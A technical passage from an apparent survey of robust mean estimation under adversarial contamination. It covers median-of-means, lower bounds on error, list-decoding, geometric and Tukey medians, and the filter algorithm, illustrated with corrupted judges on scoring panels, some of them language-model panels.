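On uncorrupted data, then, median-of-means is the weakest of the three specialised rules, and its main advantages are simplicity and a short proof. Until recently, its robustness was also better established than that of Lee and Valiant's estimator. Lee, Mckelvie and colleagues (2025) then proved in *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* that this estimator has an error floor of order σ√α under adversarial contamination, which is optimal for distributions with finite variance.

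### One corrupted input can spoil a block

The block averages that make median-of-means precise also make it easier to attack than the plain median. Split the nine original scores in order into three blocks, and set the third and ninth scores to 0:

| Block | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 0 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8, 7, 0 | 5 |

Median-of-means returns 5, while the plain average of the nine scores is 5.44 and their median is 7. The robust method does worse than the average it was meant to improve on because the two corrupted scores spoiled two of the three blocks, which also contained four honest scores.

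The size of the error depends on which blocks the corrupted scores fall in. If the zeros were the eighth and ninth scores, they would share a block and the result would be 6.67. But a random split puts two corrupted scores in different blocks three times out of four. Minsker also analyses a version that avoids the arbitrary split by using every possible block. These nine scores have 84 possible blocks of three, and the median of their averages is again 5.

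If the scale were unlimited, the two corrupted judges could move the median-of-means anywhere, while the plain median would hold until five were corrupted. An adversary has to corrupt half of the blocks, and one input is enough to corrupt a block, so the breakdown point is about k/(2n), or 1/(2m). The standard guarantee uses 24 blocks for δ = 5%, so twelve corrupted inputs are enough to break the estimate, whether the sample has 240 inputs or 24 million. Withstanding a corrupted fraction α takes more than 2αn blocks, so the number of blocks has to grow with the sample.

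### Choosing the blocks against an adversary

De Juan and Mazuelas worked out what median-of-means achieves when the number of blocks grows. Earlier results covered additive contamination, but only for samples small enough that random error dominates, so they did not determine the error floor.

The proof extends the rank argument for the median. An adversary who changes αn inputs changes at most αn block averages. The result must therefore lie between two honest block averages, one αn ranks below the middle and the other αn ranks above it. As a share of the k blocks, αn ranks are αn/k, which equals αm. Randomness in the honest blocks adds a little more, and the total shift away from the middle is

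s = αm + √( log(2/δ) / (2k) ).

Let Q_m(q) be the value such that the error of an honest block average is below it with probability q. If s is below 1/2, then with probability 1 − δ the error of median-of-means is at most the larger of Q_m(1/2 + s) and −Q_m(1/2 − s). The error therefore depends on the middle of the distribution of block averages, whereas the trimmed mean's error depends on the tails of the inputs.

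If the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives

Q_m(1/2 + s) ≤ σ / √( m(1/2 − s) ).

Larger blocks have more precise averages, which lowers this bound, but they also bring s closer to 1/2, which raises it. De Juan and Mazuelas balance the two effects with

k = max{ ⌈log(2/δ) / (1/2 − 1/γ)²⌉, ⌈γαn⌉ },

where γ is a number above 2 and at most 2.5. With γ = 2.5 and δ = 5%, the first expression is 369 and the second is 2.5αn. A sample of 10,000 inputs with 1% corrupted would have 369 blocks of 27. A sample of a million would have 25,000 blocks of 40, and from there on the block size stays the same. Since there must be at least as many inputs as blocks, the theorem doesn't apply below 369 inputs, and no realistic panel of judges is that large.

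With this choice, the error is within a constant factor of the best possible under finite variance, which can't fall below order σ√α. The theorem holds for α up to 0.4, compared with 0.13 for the trimmed mean and 0.36 for Catoni's estimator. These limits come from particular proofs, so they can't be used to rank the estimators by how much corruption each can withstand. Averaging also contributes little to the 0.4 limit, because at α = 0.4 and γ = 2.5 the formula gives n blocks of one input each, which makes the method the plain median.

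The constant is very large, about 135 for γ = 2.5, so when 1% of the inputs are corrupted the theorem guarantees only that the floor is at most 13.5σ. Most of its size comes from simplifications in the last steps. Applying the Chebyshev bound above directly to blocks of 40 gives a floor of 0.5σ for unlimited data, and blocks of 25 give 0.4σ.

Median-of-means also works when the variance is infinite. If the inputs only have a finite moment of order 1 + r, for some r between 0 and 1, the same number of blocks as before gives a floor of order α^(r/(1+r)), which is again optimal. For r = 0.5 this is the cube root of α, or about 0.22 at α = 1%, in units of a scale that replaces σ. The tolerance stays at 0.4 however small r is, while the limit for Catoni's estimator falls to 0.26 at r = 0.5 and to 0.16 at r = 0.1.

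### Lower floors for better-behaved data

When the honest inputs have lighter tails or a symmetric distribution, choosing a different number of blocks gives a lower error floor. The values in the table omit all constants, so they are useful for comparing orders of magnitude but not for predicting an error.

| Honest distribution | Number of blocks | Floor of median-of-means | At α = 0.01 | Best possible order |
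|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | Proportional to αn | σ√α | 0.1σ | The same |
| Sub-Gaussian | Proportional to α^(2/3)n | σα^(2/3) | 0.046σ | σα√(log(1/α)), or 0.021σ |
| Symmetric, with a further condition | Fixed share of n | σα | 0.01σ | The same |

The exponent 2/3 comes from choosing the block size m to balance two errors. Corruption shifts the median's rank by a share αm of the blocks. Block averages have a standard deviation of σ/√m, so this moves the result by about αm · σ/√m = ασ√m, which grows with the block size. The block averages also remain skewed, which separates their median from their mean by about σ/m, and this error shrinks with the block size. The two errors are equal when m is α^(−2/3), or about 22 inputs per block at α = 1%, and each is then σα^(2/3).

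The same argument explains why median-of-means is not optimal for light tails. Larger blocks let the adversary do more damage, and smaller blocks leave the block means more skewed. De Juan and Mazuelas use an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, to prove that no number of blocks gives a floor of lower order than α^(2/3) for every sub-exponential distribution. The sub-exponential class allows somewhat heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian class. For sub-Gaussian data, the evidence is a simulation with ten million inputs from a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a Gaussian. The adversary replaced the largest inputs with copies of the smallest, and none of the block sizes tested gave a floor of lower order than α^(2/3).

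The upper bound for light tails also needs very large samples. With exactly α^(2/3)n blocks, the theorem allows a 5% failure probability only when there are at least about 293,000 inputs.

With less skew, the floor is lower. If the distribution is sub-Gaussian and its first s moments match those of a Gaussian, the exponent of α rises from 2/3 to s/(s + 1). The exponent reaches 1 for symmetric distributions whose block averages are sufficiently concentrated around their middle. These include the Gaussian and Student's t distributions with finite variance. Student's t distributions have heavy tails, so symmetry can matter more than light tails for median-of-means. Because symmetric distributions have no skew for averaging to remove, any fixed block size works for this class, including blocks of one, provided that α is small enough for that size. In simulations with a Student's t distribution,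 median-of-means with blocks of five had a floor proportional to α, and the trimmed mean seemed to benefit less from the symmetry.

The user can get these lower floors only by knowing in advance what kind of data to expect. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that with the number of blocks meant for finite variance, an adversary can cause an error of order σ√α even when the honest inputs are exactly Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this as a drawback of the median-of-means framework in general. They are right about the number of blocks they use, which is proportional to the corrupted fraction. A user who was confident of Gaussian data could avoid this drawback with smaller blocks, but the bias would be larger if the data turned out to be skewed. The trimmed mean doesn't require this choice.

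## How much error must any method accept?

Every rule, including those described so far, must have an error floor above zero. The proof compares two worlds whose honest distributions P₁ and P₂ have different means μ₁ and μ₂.

1. In world 1 the adversary draws the corrupted inputs from a distribution Q₁, and in world 2 from Q₂, chosen so that the two mixtures are identical: (1 − α)P₁ + αQ₁ = (1 − α)P₂ + αQ₂.
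2. The inputs then have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the estimate that any rule computes from them.
3. Every number is at least |μ₁ − μ₂|/2 away from one of the two means. The chance of an error that large in world 1 and the chance in world 2 therefore add up to at least 1, so in one of the worlds it is at least 50%.

More data doesn't help. A larger sample shows the shape of the mixture more precisely, but the mixture is the same in both worlds.

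An adversary can do this if P₁ and P₂ are close enough. In world 1, the adversary adds inputs wherever P₂'s density curve is higher than P₁'s, until the two are level. In world 2, they add inputs wherever P₁'s curve is higher. Both worlds end up with the higher of the two curves at every point. The area to fill in each world is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The adversary has enough inputs if this distance is at most α/(1 − α).

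### The floor for Gaussian inputs

Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1. Setting this equal to α/(1 − α) gives the largest gap the adversary can hide, and half of that gap is

σ Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − α)) ).

For small α this is about 1.25ασ, the figure given earlier for an adversary who only adds inputs. At α = 10% it is 0.14σ, about the random error of an average of 50 honest inputs.

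The median reaches this limit exactly. If all the corrupted inputs lie far above the honest ones, the median converges, as the sample grows, to the point t where (1 − α)Φ(t/σ) = 1/2, which is the same expression. Diakonikolas and Kane use the two-world argument to show that the minimum error is of order α for Gaussians in any number of dimensions.

An adversary who replaces inputs can hide the gap as long as the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 2α. At α = 10%, this raises the minimum error to 0.25σ.

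### The floor when only the variance is limited

Suppose we know only that the honest inputs have a standard deviation of at most σ. In world 1, every honest input is 0, and an adversary sets a fraction α of all inputs to σ/√α. In world 2, no input is corrupted, and each is σ/√α with probability α and 0 otherwise. The variance in world 2 is σ²(1 − α), which is within the limit. The data look the same in both worlds, but the honest mean is 0 in world 1 and σ√α in world 2.

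At α = 10% the unusual values lie at 3.16σ and the two means differ by 0.32σ, so every rule is off by at least 0.16σ in one of the worlds. A two-sided version more than doubles this minimum error. Let 80% of the inputs be 0, 10% be 3.18σ and 10% be −3.18σ. One of the two tails is honest and the other is planted, but there is no way to tell which from the data. The honest mean is therefore either 0.35σ or −0.35σ. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which is off by 0.35σ in both cases. For general α, this error is σ√(α/(1 − 2α)).

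The skewed panel described earlier has the same problem. Its scores were 60% 8s, 20% 6s and 20% 1s. If all the judges are honest, the mean is 6.2. If a fifth of them are corrupt and gave the 1s, the honest mean is 7.5. A rule that has to allow for both cases can do no better than return the midpoint, 6.85, which is wrong by 0.65 either way.

The next table shows errors that no rule can avoid under Huber contamination, even with unlimited data.

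| Corrupted fraction | Gaussian inputs | Finite variance only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.10σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.35σ |
| 25% | 0.43σ | 0.71σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.41σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 4.95σ |
| 50% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error for panels of language models that score an answer on d attributes. It also proves an error guarantee for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. The two bounds agree on the random error, but the guarantee's floor, the error that remains however many judges are added, is √d times the floor in the lower bound. The paper's panels score four or five attributes, so this factor is only about 2.

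### Assumptions that lower the floor

An assumption lowers the floor if it rules out one of the two worlds. Under finite variance, a share α of the honest inputs can lie as far out as σ/√α. At α = 1%, that is 10σ, which is enough to shift the mean by 0.1σ. If the honest distribution is sub-Gaussian, 1% of the inputs can lie only about 3σ out and shift the mean by about 0.03σ. If we know the distribution is exactly Gaussian, the tails can't change separately from the rest of the curve. The adversary then has to disguise a shift of the whole curve, and the floor falls to 0.013σ.

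The same calculation works under weaker assumptions. If only the moment of order p is finite, a share α can lie at a distance proportional to α^(−1/p), which shifts the mean in proportion to α^(1 − 1/p). Setting p = 1 + r gives the exponent r/(1 + r), which matches the one de Juan and Mazuelas give for distributions with infinite variance.

The data can't fully confirm such an assumption, because the adversary controls enough inputs to fake a heavy tail or hide a real one. In the first example above, the inputs at 3.16σ could be honest draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, or the adversary could have added them to perfectly concentrated honest inputs. The assumption has to come from knowledge of how the honest inputs arise.

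A bounded scale is a weak assumption of this kind. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 10 and that a fraction α of a large panel gives 10 while everyone else gives 0. Perhaps every judge honestly gave 0 and the adversary changed a fraction α of the scores to 10. Or perhaps a fraction 2α honestly gave 10 and the adversary changed half of those scores to 0. The observed scores are the same in both cases, but the honest means are 0 and 20α, so any rule is wrong by at least 10α in one of them. That is 1.11 points when one judge in nine is corrupt.

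In a large panel, the average is never wrong by more than that, because changing a fraction α of the scores by at most 10 points each moves the average by at most 10α. So if we know only the scale, no rule has a lower worst-case floor than the average. The median returns 0 in both worlds and is wrong by 2.22 in the second. Robust rules can improve on the average's worst case only if we know that the honest scores are less spread out than the scale allows.

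### Why the limit is one half

As α approaches 1/2, the gap the adversary can hide grows without limit. At α = 1/2, the ratio α/(1 − α) equals 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the adversary can make any two distributions look alike.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a simple way for an adversary who controls half the data to force a large error on any rule that returns one number. The adversary makes the corrupted half copy the distribution of the honest half, shifted by a distance D. Swapping the labels "honest" and "corrupted" leaves the data unchanged, so the rule is wrong by at least D/2 in one of the two cases, and D can be as large as the adversary likes.

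Suppose eight judges give scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 2, 3, 3, 4. If half of them are corrupt, the honest average could be 7 or 3. Choosing the larger group doesn't help when most judges are corrupt, because that group may be the corrupt one. If a panel of language models stays accurate with a malicious majority, as in some reported tests, either the corrupt members didn't imitate honest ones or the rule used information beyond the scores. Machines that have to agree by exchanging messages can face a stricter limit of one third corrupt.

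### Returning a short list instead of one answer

The two groups of judges do narrow the answer to two values. Charikar and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on clustering and develop it under the name list-decodable learning. The method returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth, but it doesn't identify which one.

Let h = 1 − α be the honest fraction, which the original papers write as α. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) explain in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* that the list needs at least about 1/h entries. If the data form 1/h equally large groups far apart, any of them could be the honest one, so the list has to include a value near each.

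Charikar and colleagues also give a short proof that 2/h entries are enough. They call a set of inputs stable if it contains at least hn inputs and its mean moves by at most ε when one keeps any h²n/2 or more of them. The procedure is:

1. Find a stable set that shares at most h²n/2 inputs with each set already on the list.
2. Add it to the list, and repeat until no such set remains.
3. Return the mean of each set.

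Each set on the list contains at least hn of the n inputs and the overlaps are small, so the list has at most 2/h sets. Suppose the honest inputs form a stable set. They must share at least h²n/2 inputs with some set on the list, or the procedure would have added them. The mean of the shared inputs is within ε of both the honest mean and that set's mean, so those two means are at most 2ε apart.

The adversary can therefore either submit inputs that resemble the honest ones, which can shift the honest inputs' mean only slightly, or submit inputs that look different, which form a separate group and take up another place on the list.

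The list-decoding guarantee is of little use for a single score on a fixed scale. Any mean between 0 and 10 is within 1.67 points of 1.67, 5 or 8.33, so anyone can write down that list without looking at the data. List-decoding becomes useful when each input has many coordinates, because the number of points needed in such a grid grows exponentially with the dimension.

Searching for stable sets also takes exponential time. Charikar and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that gives every input its own estimate, keeps these estimates inside a small ellipse, and reduces the weight of inputs that stretch it. If the honest inputs have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, it returns a list of order 1/h with an error of order

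σ √( log(2/h) / h ).

### Progress on the error

Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that this is close to the best possible error for that class, which is of order σ/√h. For Gaussian inputs, they showed that the best possible error is much smaller, of order σ√(log(1/h)). The two expressions are 3.2σ and 1.5σ when one input in ten is honest, and 10σ and 2.1σ when one in a hundred is.

Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm for Gaussians looks for polynomials of degree t that behave differently on the data than they would on honest inputs, and removes the inputs responsible. Its error is of order h^(−1/(2t)), up to logarithmic factors, so a higher degree gives a more accurate list. But the number of inputs needed and the running time grow roughly as the dimension raised to a power proportional to t. They also give evidence that this growth is hard to avoid for a broad class of algorithms.

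An error above σ is large, and for years nobody knew whether a longer list could reduce it at will. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that it can. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a list of length

exp( O( log²(1/h) / ε² ) )

contains a candidate within ε of the true mean, whatever the dimension, and no method can do with a list of lower order in the exponent. If we ignore the constant and take h = 1/4, an error of 0.5 needs about 2,200 candidates and an error of 0.1 needs about 10⁸³. The efficient version of the method also needs a sample that grows exponentially with the length of the list. The result settles what is possible in principle, but it isn't a practical procedure for high accuracy.

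It also depends on knowing the spread of the honest inputs. Charikar and colleagues considered Gaussians whose spread has a known upper limit but may be smaller in some unknown direction. For these Gaussians, when one input in ten is honest, even 2^(d−1) candidates in d dimensions can all miss the mean by at least 0.32σ with probability at least 1/2. In 20 dimensions, that is more than 500,000 candidates.

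### Choosing from the list with trusted inputs

If a few inputs are known to be honest, they can be used to pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and they expect about log m trusted inputs to be enough for a list of m candidates.

One way to choose is to compare the candidates in pairs and eliminate the one in each pair that is closer to fewer trusted inputs. Suppose one candidate is the true mean and all the others are at least 4σ away from it. By Chebyshev's inequality, a trusted input is closer to a given wrong candidate with probability at most 1/4. As in the proof for median-of-means, the chance that at least half of t trusted inputs are closer to the wrong candidate is at most exp(−t/8). With ten candidates, the true mean has to win nine comparisons, and 42 trusted inputs keep the total chance of failure below 5%. With twenty candidates,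 48 are enough.

But even without the list, the average of 42 trusted inputs estimates a single number with a random error of only 0.15σ. In d dimensions the error is about σ√(d/42), which reaches 4.9σ when d is 1,000, while the error of the list doesn't grow with d. The untrusted data are therefore worth using mainly when there are far fewer trusted inputs than dimensions.

Some trusted inputs are necessary. If k of them were enough, one could draw groups of k inputs from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each group. A group is entirely honest with probability about h^k, so a list of order (1/h)^k answers would probably include a good one. Any lower limit on the length of the list therefore sets a lower limit on k. An error below 0.32σ requires at least 30 trusted inputs under Charikar and colleagues' bound, for Gaussians of unknown spread in 100 dimensions with one input in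 ten honest.

When the spread is known, the longer lists of Chen and colleagues reduce the error to ε with on the order of log²(1/h)/ε⁴ trusted inputs, in any dimension. Averaging only the trusted inputs takes about d/ε² of them in d dimensions. With h = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, using the untrusted data reduces the number of trusted inputs needed only above about 190 dimensions. A panel that scores an answer on four or five criteria would therefore do better to average only the judges it trusts.

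## What changes when each input is a list of numbers?

A judge that scores an answer for accuracy, clarity and style returns three numbers, and a machine that helps train a model may return millions. An input of d numbers is a point in d dimensions. The error of an estimate is its Euclidean distance from the true mean μ, or the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the d coordinates.

Applying a one-dimensional rule, such as the median, to each coordinate separately can produce a large total error, because small errors in many coordinates add up. If σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate, an error of 0.1σ in each of 100 coordinates puts the estimate √(100 × 0.01σ²) = σ away from the mean. With 10,000 coordinates, the distance is 10σ. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the coordinate-wise median of Gaussian inputs with d coordinates can have an error floor of order ασ√d, which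 is √d times the unavoidable minimum.

An adversary can cause errors of this size with inputs that look ordinary. Suppose that 90% of the inputs are Gaussian in 100 independent coordinates, and the other 10% all lie exactly σ above the mean in every coordinate. In any one coordinate, about one honest value in six is higher. Across all coordinates, the corrupted inputs are 10σ from the mean, about as far as a typical honest input. With unlimited data, the average is off by 0.1σ in each coordinate, or σ in total. The coordinate-wise median does worse here, with an error of 0.14σ in each coordinate, or 1.4σ in total.

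Treating coordinates separately can also produce a result that resembles none of the inputs. Suppose three judges each divide ten points among three criteria and give (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), although every judge awarded ten points.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each input as a whole. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to the inputs:

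minimise ‖x_1 − y‖ + … + ‖x_n − y‖ over all points y.

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For the three judges above, it is (3.33, 3.33, 3.33). *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2013) shows that in Euclidean space it is always a weighted average of the inputs.

Imagine that a string connects y to each input and that all the strings have the same tension. The geometric median is the point where the pulls balance. Unless y coincides with an input, this means

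Σ (x_j − y) / ‖x_j − y‖ = 0.

An input a million units away pulls no harder than one nearby. Solving the equation for y gives a weighted average in which each input's weight is 1/‖x_j − y‖. The weights depend on the unknown y, so the Weiszfeld iteration starts from a guess and repeats

y_new = Σ w_j x_j / Σ w_j, where w_j = 1/‖x_j − y_old‖,

until y stops moving. Practical versions need a special rule for the case where y lands exactly on an input, because its weight would then be infinite. Acharya and colleagues use a modified version of this kind for their panels.

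Suppose four honest judges score an answer on two criteria and give (6, 7), (8, 7), (7, 6) and (7, 8), while a corrupted fifth judge gives (0, 0). The average is (5.6, 5.6). Starting from that average, the iteration gives 6.45, 6.62 and 6.67 in both coordinates over its first three steps, and it converges to the geometric median at (6.69, 6.69). The corrupted judge's share of the weight falls from 20% to 2.5%. The coordinate-wise median is (7, 7), the same as the honest judges' average, so the geometric median has no advantage in this two-dimensional case.

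### Minsker's lemma and its limit

Minsker proved a guarantee that holds for any set of points, with no assumption about how they arose. If a fraction 1 − α of the points lie within a distance r of a target z, and α is below 1/2, then the geometric median lies within

r (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of z. The factor that multiplies r is 1.03 when α is 0.2, 1.34 when α is 0.4 and 3.6 when α is 0.49.

The proof uses the balance of pulls. Suppose y is at a distance D from z, with D greater than r. Seen from y, every point within r of z lies in a narrow cone around the direction of z, so it pulls y towards z with a strength of at least √(1 − r²/D²). Each of the other points can pull y away with a strength of at most 1. If

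(1 − α) √(1 − r²/D²) > α,

the net pull is towards z and y can't be the geometric median. The largest D that escapes this condition is the limit in the lemma.

The dimension does not appear in the lemma, but r usually depends on it. Gaussian inputs in d dimensions lie about σ√d from their mean, so with 100 coordinates and α = 0.2, the lemma guarantees only that the geometric median is within about 10σ of the mean.

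The actual error can be smaller than this, but it also grows with √d. In the 100-dimensional attack, a tenth of the inputs are corrupted (α = 0.1) and all pull in one direction. Almost all the honest inputs lie about 10σ from the true mean, nearly at right angles to that direction. If the estimate moves a distance s towards the corrupted inputs, the honest ones pull it back with an average strength of about s/(10σ). The pulls balance when 0.9 × s/(10σ) = 0.1, so the error is about 1.1σ. In d dimensions, the same calculation gives approximately σ√d · α/(1 − α).

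Kamath lists other simple methods with an error floor of this order, including one that discards every input far from the majority and averages the rest. A coordinate-wise or geometric median may be good enough for four or five criteria, because √d is small. But when there are thousands of coordinates, even a small corrupted fraction can make the estimate useless.

### Tukey's halfspace median

A rule can avoid the factor √d by using the inputs' positions along every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. In the attack above, the corrupted inputs all lie at 10σ along the diagonal, but the median position of all inputs along that line is off by only 0.14σ.

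John Tukey's halfspace median applies this idea to all directions at once. Draw a flat boundary through a point θ, so that it divides the space in two, and count the share of the inputs on one side. The depth of θ is the smallest share that any such boundary can leave on a side:

depth(θ) = min over directions v of the share of inputs x with v·x ≤ v·θ,

where v·x is the position of x along v. The halfspace median is the deepest point. For Gaussian inputs and α below 1/4, Kamath gives its error as order σ(√(d/n) + α). The first term is the usual random error of an average in d dimensions, and the floor no longer depends on d.

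Finding the deepest point is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do it in time polynomial in both the number of inputs and the dimension d. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative that applies a one-dimensional robust rule along a finite set of directions and combines the results, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. Even if it grew only as 2^d, 100 coordinates would require about 10³⁰ directions.

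This problem comes more from high dimension than from the median itself. Acharya and colleagues call the halfspace median prohibitive to compute in five or more dimensions. But with nine judges and five criteria, a point's depth depends on just 126 boundaries, each passing through the point and four of the inputs. For larger problems, computation was an obstacle for decades. Kamath quotes Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that the recently proposed methods could not handle even a regression on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

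### Median-of-means for vectors

Median-of-means also needs a notion of the middle when the block averages are vectors, and the choice affects how the error depends on the failure probability δ. Let V be the sum of the variances of all the coordinates and λ the largest variance in any single direction. For Gaussian inputs, Lugosi and Mendelson show that with probability 1 − δ the error of the plain average is at most

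√(V/n) + √(2λ log(1/δ)/n).

The first term covers the typical error across all d dimensions, and the second allows for an unusually large error in one direction. With 100 coordinates of variance σ² and δ = 0.1%, the two terms are 10σ/√n and 3.7σ/√n. The aim is to match this bound, up to constants, for any distribution with finite variances.

Minsker's version takes the geometric median of the block averages. It uses about 3.5 log(1/δ) blocks, or 25 for δ = 0.1%. By Chebyshev's inequality each block average is close to μ with probability at least 90%, and by the lemma the geometric median can be far from μ only if more than 7/18 of the blocks are. The resulting error bound is

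11 √( V log(1.4/δ) / n ).

For large samples, Minsker lowers the constant to 7.6, which gives a bound of about 205σ/√n in the same 100-dimensional example. The bound there is about 152σ/√n for a coordinate-wise median of the block averages and 316σ/√n for the plain average, by Chebyshev's inequality. The geometric median has a better bound than the coordinate-wise median only when d is at least 165 if δ is 10%, or at least 15,806 if δ is 1%.

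In Minsker's bound, log(1/δ) multiplies the total variance V, when it should multiply only λ. This is because the proof requires most block averages to be close to μ in Euclidean distance. More confidence requires more blocks, so each block is smaller and its average has more noise from all d coordinates. Along any one direction, however, most block averages are much closer to μ than they are in Euclidean distance. *Fast Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (2019), by Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett, identifies this as the difference between the geometric median and Lugosi and Mendelson's solution.

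Lugosi and Mendelson call their solution a median-of-means tournament, and they introduced it in *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017). It works as follows:

1. Split the inputs into k blocks and average each block.
2. For a candidate a, find all the points that are at least as close as a to half or more of the block averages. Call this set the rivals of a.
3. Return the candidate whose farthest rival is as near as possible.

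To see why this works, we can compare μ with a point b at distance D from it. A block average is closer to b than to μ only if it lies more than D/2 from μ in the direction of b. Only the noise along that line matters, and its variance for a block of m inputs is at most λ/m. If D is large enough, then with high probability μ is closer than b to most block averages, for all such b simultaneously. The rivals of μ therefore all lie within some distance r of it. The winner's rivals also lie within r of the winner, because the winner does at least as well as μ. Either μ is a rival of the winner or the winner is a rival of μ, so they are at most r apart.

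Lugosi and Mendelson's later survey uses k = 200 log(2/δ) blocks and gives the bound

max( 960 √(V/n), 240 √(λ log(2/δ)/n) ).

This bound has the right form but enormous constants, which they say they chose to keep the proof transparent. At δ = 5% the method needs 738 blocks. With the stated constants, the bound is lower than Minsker's only when δ is below about e^(−16,000). The result therefore shows what is possible in principle, but its stated constants don't justify choosing a tournament over a geometric median.

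The tournament also had no efficient algorithm because, like Tukey's median, it has to consider every direction. *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time* (2018), by Hopkins, gave the first efficient algorithm with the same form of error. As Kamath explains it, the approach tests a candidate by looking for the direction in which the most block averages lie far from it. If the number of distant averages in that direction is small, the candidate is good. Otherwise, the direction shows where to move the candidate, and about log d moves are enough.

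Finding the worst direction is the hard part, so the efficient version replaces that search with a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices instead of single directions and takes polynomial time. The program's maximum is never below the true maximum, so a low value still proves that the candidate is good. Hopkins's algorithm was slow. Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett introduced the procedure of moving the candidate and reduced the running time to order n⁴ + n²d, although n⁴ is still 10¹⁶ for 10,000 inputs.

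Olivier Catoni and Ilaria Giulini proposed an estimator that takes much less computation. It shortens every input vector above a certain length to that length and then averages. According to Lugosi and Mendelson, this nearly gives the desired bound if the inputs are slightly better behaved, with a finite moment of some order above 2, and the user knows λ approximately. The result depends on where the origin is, so it helps to estimate the mean roughly first and measure the vectors from there.

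### The filter

None of these bounds for vector median-of-means covers an adversary who corrupts a fixed fraction of a large sample. According to Kamath, every method for that problem before 2016 either took exponential time or had an error floor that grew as a power of the dimension. Two papers from 2016 avoided both problems, one by Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, and the other by Lai, Rao and Vempala.

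Both rely on the fact that corrupted inputs can't move the average far without leaving a trace in the variance. To shift the average by s in some direction, a corrupted fraction α must lie about s/α away in that direction on average. This adds roughly

α (s/α)² = s²/α

to the variance there. In the 100-dimensional attack, the shift is σ and α is 10%, so the predicted increase is about 10σ². The actual variance along the diagonal is 9.9σ², compared with σ² for honest inputs. Within each single coordinate the variance is 0.99σ², so checking the coordinates one by one reveals nothing.

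Corrupted inputs that lie in many different directions can be impossible to tell from honest ones, but they mostly cancel and do little harm. The algorithm only has to deal with those that act together. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the basic filter:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the inputs. Find the direction v in which the variance is largest, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
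2. If the variance along v is not much higher than honest inputs would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each input lies from the average along v, and remove the most extreme inputs or reduce their weight.
4. Go back to the first step.

In a two-dimensional example, 40 judges each score two criteria. Of the 36 honest judges, nine give each of the score pairs (7, 5), (3, 5), (5, 7) and (5, 3), so the honest mean is (5, 5) and the honest variance is 2 in every direction. The four corrupted judges give (7, 7). On each criterion, nine honest judges also give a 7, but none gives a 7 on both.

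The average is (5.2, 5.2). The variance of each criterion is 2.16, only 8% above the honest value, while the variance along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10) is 2.52, or 26% above it. If the filter tolerates an excess of 10%, it continues and measures the inputs along the diagonal:

| Scores | Number of judges | Distance from the average along the diagonal | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
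| (7, 7) | 4 | 2.55 | 6.48 |
| (3, 5) or (5, 3) | 18 | 1.70 | 2.88 |
| (7, 5) or (5, 7) | 18 | 1.13 | 1.28 |

Removing the most extreme tenth eliminates the four corrupted judges. In the next round the variance is 2 in every direction, and the filter returns (5, 5). The coordinate-wise median also gives (5, 5) here. The filter does better in high dimensions, where the median's errors in individual coordinates add up.

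On real data, the filter will usually remove some honest inputs too, but it only has to remove more corrupted inputs than honest ones. For Gaussian data, it can find a cut-off beyond which there are far more inputs than a Gaussian tail allows, and remove those inputs. At least two thirds of them will be corrupted. Another version works without exact knowledge of the tails. It scores each of the αn most extreme inputs by its squared distance along v, and removes each with a probability proportional to its score. When the variance is too high, corrupted inputs account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter removes at least as many of them as honest ones. With probability at least 2/3, it never removes more than a fraction 6α of the honest inputs in total.

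Reducing the weights of inputs instead of removing inputs at random makes the outcome certain, but can take as many as αn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that in tests on real data with planted outliers, the random version usually needed only a few rounds.

Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm first removes the extreme outliers. It then keeps the ordinary average in the half of the directions with the smallest variances, where corruption can't have moved it far, and repeats the process in the remaining half, so 100 dimensions take about seven rounds. The error still grows with the dimension d, but only as √(log d).

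### Stability

The proof that the filter works separates luck from malice. It first states what a sample of honest inputs must look like, and then shows that no adversary can defeat the filter when the sample has this property. Scale the inputs so that σ = 1. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of honest inputs stable, with parameters α and β, if every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of them satisfies two conditions in every direction:

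- the subset's mean is within β of μ;
- its average squared distance from μ is within β²/α of 1.

The conditions must hold for every large subset because an adversary may delete whichever honest inputs they like.

Stability explains why a normal variance certifies the average. Let g be the distance between the mean of the remaining honest inputs and the mean of the corrupted ones. Along the line that joins the two means,

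total variance = (1 − α) × honest variance + α × corrupted variance + α(1 − α)g².

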